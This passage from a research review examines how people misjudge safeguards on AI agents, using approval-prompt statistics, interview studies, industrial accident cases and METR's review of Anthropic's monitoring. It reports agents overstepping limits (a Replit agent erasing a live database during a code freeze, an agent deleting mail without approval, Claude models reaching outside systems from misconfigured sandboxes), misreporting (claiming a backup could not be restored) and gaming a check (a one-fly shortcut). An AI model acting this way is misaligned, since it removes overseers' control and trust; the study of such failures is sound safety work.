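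The summaries in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the program that would have to produce them missed 7 of 120 violations and could not reach a verdict on 6 more. An operator who has learned to rely on the summary might be more likely to approve a request when the summary leaves out the problem. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with wrong or incomplete summaries. They also warn that people may become habituated when unsafe requests are rare, whereas half the requests in their experiment were unsafe. They did not preregister their analyses, so they present the results as exploratory.

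Even this experiment did not hold the safeguard's strength fixed. An approval prompt stops whatever the person refuses, so a clearer screen made the safeguard stronger as well as easier to understand. Participants also rated their confidence in single decisions, rather than estimating the share of unsafe requests they would let through. Separating legibility from strength would take something like two automated reviewers with the same miss rates, one working from rules that people can read and the other opaque. Operators would then predict how much of each kind of overreach their reviewer will stop.

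## Usage records, workplace observation and interviews

Few experiments study people who have worked with the same automated system for years. Researchers can study such people through workplace observation, software records and interviews, but can't decide who uses which safeguard for which work, so it is harder to tell what causes what.

### Signallers who leave the automation alone

Balfe and colleagues compared what railway signallers did at work with how much they said they trusted their automation. The system, Automated Route Setting (ARS), reads the timetable, sets routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some run late. Signallers can switch it off for one stretch of track or set a route before it does. They rarely turn it off completely, but they often step in briefly.

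The researchers made 24 observations of 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. Every five seconds, an observer noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", such as reading a newspaper. This gave 1,080 entries per observation. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale.

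On average, signallers spent 48% of the time purely monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time. These shares varied greatly between signallers, even at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic. The researchers therefore sorted the signallers at each workstation into low, medium and high groups for each activity, and compared the answers of the low and high groups. This analysis covered 19 people.

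Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and agreed more strongly that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The groups did not differ on statements about its competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most.

The method probably explains part of that contrast. Laboratory researchers make the automation more reliable for some people than for others, but these signallers all used the same system. They all agreed that it performs well in normal conditions, and a shared opinion can't explain why some intervene more than others. Reliability could therefore matter a great deal to signallers without showing up in this comparison.

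The link between understanding and intervention could also have several causes. Signallers who understand ARS may see less need to step in, or those who step in less may learn more about what ARS does by itself. Some may like ARS and rate everything about it favourably. This may be why the low-intervention group agreed more that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, even though it doesn't show which route it will set next. The 19 statements and three activities also allowed 57 comparisons, of which nine were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three.

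Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to say that ARS is easy to understand and that they had confidence in its decisions even when they were uncertain about one. The study didn't test whether signallers understood ARS correctly or whether their interventions were necessary, so it can't show whether the more trusting signallers were better calibrated or complacent.

Signallers do seem to have known where ARS was weak. They agreed that it works well when trains run normally and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Ann, in the earlier example, didn't make this kind of distinction. But signallers can see what happens to a train after ARS sets its route, and operators of safeguards rarely get that kind of feedback.

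### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Records from coding agents cover far more people than anyone could observe in person, but they show only what people clicked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It interprets the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which it had earlier called approval fatigue.

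Users may well approve prompts carelessly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But, as with browser warnings, the approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose two users each approve 97% of 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses nine of the dangerous prompts and 21 harmless ones that look odd. A careless user refuses 30 prompts at random, which will usually include none of the dangerous ones.

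The comparison with plans has a similar problem. People reject plans for many reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as a design they dislike. A plan also contains many decisions, and one objection is enough to reject it. If a plan contains 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the chance of rejection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

A user who is no stricter about each decision in a plan than about each prompt could therefore produce both figures.

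Settings files show that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. A rule allowing Python names only one program but in effect permits any command, because a Python script can delete files or upload them. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Even if they are shares only of those with a rule, about 24% of active users had in effect allowed any command.

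Some of these users may not have realised how much they were allowing, while others may have decided that they didn't want prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and people who choose that mode are presumably giving up the safeguard knowingly rather than misjudging it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

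### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and under auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

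Users choose their own mode, so this was not a randomised comparison. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, where serious harm is easiest to do. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. The percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Auto mode would have a higher rate of seriously harmful sessions if the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often.

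The rating may also make manual approval look worse than it is, because a user who knowingly accepted a risky action the agent proposed had not explicitly asked for it. The result still agrees with the tester experiment, though Anthropic doesn't report how much protection people expected in either case.

### What practitioners see and what stays hidden

To learn what people think is happening, researchers have to ask them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Practitioners mostly learn what an agent does from the traces it leaves. In the survey, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they check its logs or stated reasoning.

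They are less sure how the agent decides what to do, when it will ask permission and where their data goes. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

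Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of agents as partial or absent, whereas 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The two groups may simply have differed, or interviewees may have discovered gaps in their knowledge when they had to explain it, as people did in the research on zippers and can openers. Even in the survey, 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents reported both full understanding and this doubt. Those answers can be consistent, since someone may distrust agents' reports because they know how agents work.

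Many people trust agents despite such gaps. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." Others trusted agents because of good experiences, a controlled environment or their employer's safeguards. Relying on a controlled environment can be reasonable, since an operator can check a sandbox's limits without knowing the agent's reasoning.

A limit can also hold exactly as written and still allow more than the operator intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Nearly all survey respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. An agent with read-only access can't delete anything, but it can read a password and later send it elsewhere. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, but they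 can follow that rule only if they know which files contain such data.

### Trust that changes with the task

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
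| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 raised this as a concern. One had told the agent to send it and still expected it to pause. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is regret over what an agent did without approval, even when it did the job well. They suggest that trust fell because a sent email can't be undone and other people see it. The email was also the least successful task, so weaker results may explain part of the drop in trust.

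The researchers describe the students as calibrating their trust to each task. Trust varied between tasks, but the study did not compare it with how reliable the agent was at each one. The students also gave their ratings afterwards, so the low score for the email shows how they reacted to a surprise, whereas calibrated trust would have led them to expect the problem. In the schedule task, eight students were also surprised that the agent saved a file.

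The students strongly preferred to approve important actions themselves (4.60 out of 5). Yan's participants showed a similar preference in the rules they wrote, but then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the agent asked them about. Wanting an approval prompt is therefore weak evidence that someone will use it well.

### Plans, tests and results as substitutes for watching

Few developers watch an agent closely enough to catch a mistake as it happens. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and instructions in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored agents, perhaps because they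 gave them small tasks that finished quickly. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers turned to other work while they waited.

Reviewing an agent's work is slow, so the developers interviewed used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

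Developers save a lot of time by checking an agent's plan or test results instead of everything it does. This works as long as the plan or tests closely track what the developer cares about. People who reject 39% of plans may be putting their effort into a document that the agent doesn't always follow. Tests check the finished code and reveal little about how the agent produced it, so the code can pass every test even if the agent uploaded a password while writing it.

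*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi also worked on the developer interviews.) One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and checking it against that range would not have revealed the error.

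The scientists at first believed that the agent had succeeded, and discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed its steps. Their check was highly legible, since anyone could predict which numbers would pass, but they had misjudged what passing it proved. As in the apartment experiments, people could predict a result without noticing the flaw behind it.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A trained model might have worked, but Ryo, the lead researcher, favoured a simple speed cutoff because it appeared as a line on a graph and was easy to check against the fly's movement. The graph could reveal labels that made no sense for a walking fly, but it would still look plausible if every label were shifted by one video frame. An agent can cause that shift when it moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items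 from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

The team also debated how much method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions leave less room for shortcuts, but the scientists have to foresee which shortcuts to rule out, and few people would think to write "do not use one fly". Reading the full record afterwards avoids that problem but takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 7,230 words, half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

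### What people say and what they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, which is not a reliable difference. Careful code review was therefore a poor sign that a developer approved actions carefully.

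Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not cause the carelessness, since some other difference between the groups could explain both. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and they also approved actions less carefully.

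Approving an action without close review is often sensible when it is familiar and harmless. This is harder to justify when the agent asks to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved this way. Some developers may be relying on their ability to interrupt the agent instead. In the survey, 57% said they watch its output and step in when necessary, and Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often. Interrupting works only if the person is watching and has time to stop the action.

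Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful developers are more likely to read diffs.

All of these answers are self-reports, and people's descriptions of their own attention depend on the question. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they pay close attention to them, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention without saying they read carefully. About a third said they looked mainly at which file a request named, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Comparing these answers with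 Anthropic's 97% can't show that people exaggerate, because nobody has matched the respondents' answers with their own clicks.

People also ask for more records than they use. In the same survey, 57.9% wanted permanent logs of what agents do, but 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 20% of Wu's developers log or audit an agent's actions. If more of them did, they would probably open the logs mainly after something had gone wrong.

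## Accidents and audits in which people misjudged a safeguard

Accident investigators read records that almost nobody reads routinely, and can often establish what a safeguard did, what the people relying on it believed, and what those people could see at the time. In the cases they describe, people misjudged a safeguard for three main reasons: its mechanism was hidden from them, a display misled them, or they misunderstood a mechanism they could have looked up.

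| Case | What people believed | What was true | Main source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A relief valve had closed | It was stuck open | Misleading display |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | The machine could hardly overdose anyone | A software fault could get past its protections | Hidden mechanism, made worse by cryptic error codes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The pilots knew every system that could move the tail | One more system could push the nose down | Hidden mechanism |
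| Asiana 214, 2013 | The autothrottle would prevent a dangerous loss of speed | It would not do so in its current mode | Readable mechanism, wrongly understood |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent would change nothing during a "code freeze" | Nothing enforced the freeze | Readable instruction, wrongly understood |
| Summer Yue's inbox, 2026 | An agent would wait for approval | It lost the instruction to wait | Readable instruction, wrongly understood |

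### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes before operators shut another valve further down the pipe. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators relied on this light, believed the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications.

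The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. If a valve like this sticks once in every 50 openings, operators who compare its position with a light wired to the command will find the light 98% accurate, even though it reveals none of the failures. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, described earlier, had a similar fault, because it displayed the user's choice even when the agent went ahead without approval.

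The operators had other evidence, which btw.media lists as hot drain piping, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. These signs were less clear at the time than they look now, because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the valve had already been leaking, so hot piping was not unusual. Two other lights correctly showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one light, nobody knows why the operators missed the other, and they took eight minutes to discover the closed valves.

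*The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, accepts that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Other investigations blamed operator error, but this report traces the mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and an unheeded warning. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had reported that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off emergency cooling in a similar incident. The engineer had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones.

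The Commission also thought that years without evidence of harm to the public had turned a belief in the plants' safety into a conviction. Such a record can prove little. By the rule of three, 400 accident-free years of reactor operation would show only that each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident was below 0.75%. With the 72 reactors then operating in the United States, that limit still allowed for an accident about every two years.

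The rules did not help people judge the danger either. The Commission found that the safety regulations were so long and complicated that complying with them took immense effort, and people came to treat compliance as safety. Inspectors could check compliance with each written regulation, but the regulations and the plants' designs concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a huge pipe breaking, and this accident began with a small leak.

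### Protections that moved into software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on court testimony and correspondence with regulators.

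The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, so a patient would receive an enormous dose if the strong beam came on without the target in place. The older Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of this protection.

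In Texas in March 1986, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register a correction made in that time, so the screen displayed the right prescription while the machine was set up wrongly. When the operator started the treatment, it stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The only explanation at hand called this a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen also reported that the patient had received far less than the prescribed dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

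Pressing the key made sense given what operators had learned. One testified to being told about so many safety mechanisms that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. Malfunction messages were also common and usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 on some days. Operators could not tell from the code whether an interruption was an emergency.

AECL could read the software, yet it misjudged the protections too. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The company was confident partly because it had reused some of the software from its older machines. After the Texas accidents, a physicist found the same software fault in the Therac-20, where it only blew fuses because the separate circuits cut off the beam. The older software's good record had depended partly on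 hardware that the new machine lacked.

Leveson and Turner blame the accidents not only on software bugs but also on poor software engineering, the lack of independent hardware protection, and AECL's habit of announcing that it had fixed the problem before it knew the cause. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machine and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but the Texas accidents happened the following year.

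### A function that pilots had not been told about

Boeing gave the 737 MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up further in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Two crashes followed, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

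Before the first crash, Boeing's flight manual did not describe MCAS, and airlines did not train pilots on it. The Lion Air crew could feel the controls shaking and see warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. They felt the nose going down and countered it more than 20 times, but nothing in the cockpit indicated which system was moving the tail. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed should also have appeared, but Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display that the airline had not bought.

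Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The pilots were the safeguard against a fault in MCAS, and Boeing overestimated how well that safeguard worked. It had expected crews to treat such a fault like any other unwanted movement of the tail and cut power to the motor within seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

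The same aircraft had flown the night before with the same faulty sensor. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. So people can sometimes control a hidden mechanism if they have a switch that stops its effects. But the first crew's report was incomplete, and the next crew did not learn what had worked.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines instructions for dealing with such a fault, and Boeing told them about MCAS. This written guidance did not prepare the Ethiopian crew in the second crash to manage the failure under pressure. They cut power to the tail's motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's manual wheel far enough. Power to the motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed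 MCAS and inadequate guidance. US investigators agreed about MCAS but thought the crew's handling of speed and thrust had also contributed.

### A documented mode that a crew misunderstood

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The plane had an autothrottle, which controls engine power. In most modes, it turns itself on and adds power if the plane flies too slowly. The pilot flying the approach mistakenly believed that this protection was always available.

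The plane was too high, and the pilot selected a mode that would normally bring it down faster. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the plane began to climb towards it. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the power where the pilot set it, even if the plane becomes too slow. The speed fell to about 103 knots, below the intended 137.

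The instrument panel showed the word HOLD next to an accurate speed display, and Boeing's manual stated that the autothrottle would not engage automatically in this situation. An Asiana instructor had warned trainees about this after being surprised by HOLD in flight. The mechanism was therefore open to inspection, but reading the panel correctly meant remembering an exception to a rule that usually applied. A Windows administrator makes the same kind of mistake after learning that deny rules always take precedence and then meeting a case in which they don't.

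The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the crew's mismanagement of the approach and poor monitoring of speed as the main causes of the crash. It also found that such a mistake was more likely because the automation was complex and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it inadequately. An FAA test pilot had raised concerns about similar behaviour in the Boeing 787 during tests in 2010. According to the NTSB, a working wake-up function would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash.

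These findings make the case hard to classify. A manual can contain the key sentence and still leave most readers misunderstanding the mechanism, so a mechanism that an expert calls documented may in practice be hidden from a tired crew.

### Plain instructions to AI agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission, but the agent ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The Register and Fortune reported the incident from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

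Lemkin could see in the conversation that the agent had received the instruction. The screen did not show that the freeze was only an instruction, with no enforced limit behind it. Lemkin wrote afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

In the same incident, Lemkin also briefly trusted the backup too little. After the deletion, the agent's output stated that the earlier database could not be restored. Lemkin believed this at first, then tried the restore function and found that it worked. Lemkin's excessive trust in the freeze had also come from what appeared in the chat. Testing the restore function on a copy of the database beforehand would have given better evidence than anything the agent wrote.

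Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. The separation would protect the live data whether or not the agent followed instructions.

Summer Yue's agent had a similarly plain rule, which Yan quotes as "confirm before acting". Yue publicly called the loss of the emails a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success on the test inbox. This is useful evidence because Yue described the belief directly, while most accounts of overtrust infer it from what people did. But Yue said this afterwards and may have remembered feeling surer than was the case.

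In both agent cases, people could read the words but couldn't tell under what conditions they would work, so someone could reasonably class them as hidden mechanisms instead. The evidence is also weaker than for the aircraft. The Indonesian and American investigators had flight recorders and could demand documents, while the published accounts of the two agents come mostly from the people involved and, in Lemkin's case, the company that sold the product.

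### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

An audit can raise doubts about a safeguard before it fails. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. It based this rating on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. An appendix describes these safeguards, which include automated checks of agents' records after the fact, sandboxes, and classifiers that block actions.

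METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

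Two people can agree on a level of risk but disagree about what keeps it low. In an invented example, the chance of disaster is the chance that a model is misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned model can cause a disaster, times the chance that monitoring fails to stop it.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Gets past monitoring | Chance of disaster | Chance once models are fully capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
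| Dana's estimate | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Eli's estimate | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

Dana and Eli would both agree that the risk is one in 1,000. But Eli expects 50 times as much risk as Dana does if models become fully capable and nothing else changes. METR's reasons are more like Eli's, so its agreement with Anthropic only weakly supports relying on the same safeguards with a stronger model.

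Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However carefully outsiders read the public report, they would therefore have had good reason to trust the monitoring more than people who had seen the rest of the evidence did.

METR formed its doubts in a fairly brief review that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not plant test cases to measure how much the monitoring caught. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

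In November, METR published two further assessments based on much more access. They concerned a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. But it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge for themselves which is best.

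Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if they depend on opaque judgement. In Cotra's view, the science is not yet ready for the audits of AI companies that people discuss, because the companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to test whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

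Even a company with full access can overlook a safeguard that isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of those risks for the worse.

### Selection, hindsight and missing denominators

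The six incidents became well known because something went badly wrong. Nobody investigates a flight where the pilot misunderstands HOLD but happens to keep the power up, or a session where an agent happens to obey a rule that nothing enforces. A collection of accidents will therefore contain many misjudged safeguards whether people misjudge them often or rarely.

The mix of cases also cannot show which kind of safeguard people are most likely to misjudge. Suppose 100,000 operators rely on readable rules and 30% misjudge them, while 10,000 rely on hidden mechanisms and 90% misjudge those. If one misjudgement in 1,000 leads to an accident, there will be 30 accidents with readable rules and nine with hidden mechanisms, even though operators are three times as likely to misjudge hidden mechanisms.

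Hindsight distorts individual accounts too. In an experiment the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who were not told, and considered different facts in the description important. An investigator who knows the valve was open will pick out the hot drain pipe from among 100 alarms. The operators' failure to notice it then looks more careless than it was, and the display looks more misleading than it may have seemed to anyone before the accident.

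Case evidence is much better at showing how a misjudgement happened than how often misjudgements happen. Investigators can establish how the valve light was wired, for example, without knowing how often valves stick. Near misses strengthen this evidence because they show the same cause without the disaster that made people look for it, as the Therac-20's blown fuses, the Lion Air flight the night before the crash and the earlier emergency cooling mistake did. Comparing near misses with accidents also helps show what prevented harm, such as the hardware that cut off the Therac-20's beam.

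Estimating how often people misjudge a safeguard requires examining all the occasions on which they relied on one, not only those that ended in harm. Anthropic's 2026 search came closer to this. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems from environments that were meant to be offline but were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

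The rate at which people misjudge a sandbox is the fraction of the environments they believed were sealed that were actually open, including those in which the model never tried to get out. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts doesn't measure that rate, because most of those transcripts probably came from work in which no one wrongly believed that the internet was out of reach.

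## Designing safeguards that responsible people can judge

Trying to open a web page from inside Anthropic's misconfigured test environments could have revealed that they were not offline. Designers can make checks like this routine and reduce how much an operator has to predict. A single product can do both in several ways.

### Firm limits around an opaque reviewer

Ordinary code can block the worst actions and leave the rest to a model. An operator then knows which harms the code prevents without understanding the model. Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's deny rules work this way.

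The model handles cases that no rule covers. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A deny rule would have helped only if someone had thought to ban that role.

*Janus* (2026) describes a system that records what an agent proposes and applies fixed checks before the action takes effect. In its experiment, a model approving loans followed the lending rule when its instructions included it, so the checks blocked nothing. When the instructions omitted the rule, the model approved six loans outside its mandate, and the fixed check blocked all six.

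The researchers also tried a stand-in that approved everything. In one version of this test, the check refused all 20 requests that the agent had declared as over the mandate, but paid four others whose declarations understated the request. In another version, it refused all 21 declared requests and paid three understated ones. The check never compared a declaration with its source, so an operator who reads "no loans over the limit" should expect it to block only loans that the agent declares as over the limit.

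Firm limits also block some legitimate work. An agent that cannot permanently delete anything cannot help when a customer asks a company to erase their data. Many harmful actions, such as sending an ordinary email to the wrong person, look just like permitted ones, so the operator still depends on the model to avoid them.

The code that enforces a limit may also contain mistakes, and these matter more if people rely on the code completely. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems they surveyed came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. They think such a proof is worth attempting because enforcement code is a fairly small part of an agent.

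### Previews of what a rule would have done

A preview applies a proposed rule to recorded actions and lists which ones it would have allowed or blocked. Suppose an administrator wants to let an agent email any company address without asking. The preview might show that the rule would have let through three messages last month to a mailing list with outside members. The administrator learns about the mistake before the rule takes effect.

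Previews should be most useful for rules that generalise from one decision. Yan cites a test with simulated users in which an assistant turned single decisions into broader rules, and a rule that suited one case did not necessarily fit a later one.

Previews could also reveal overlapping permissions. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can write "grant access to calendar for July", and a model turns this into a formal permission for the user to review. If two permissions overlap, removing one may not end the agent's access, because the other may still allow it. The user has to keep track of this, but a preview could list the calendar entries the agent could still read.

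The evidence for previews is indirect. The Expandable Grid helped people with file permissions by showing the combined effect of their rules, and a preview similarly shows a rule's effect on a sample of actions. But past actions measure false alarms better than misses. If an agent took 12,000 actions last month and 12 were dangerous, a rule that would have stopped all 12 could still have a miss rate as high as 22%.

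A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked, and it might have found another route to the same result. And the company has to keep detailed records, which may contain the data it is trying to protect.

### Error rates for each kind of action

A vendor can test a safeguard on labelled examples and publish separate miss and false alarm rates for each type of action, such as deletions or data sharing, as Anthropic partly did for auto mode. These figures can give an operator the knowledge Ben had in the earlier example, rather than Ann's.

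Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures for agents themselves. They argue that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their safety score is

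1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

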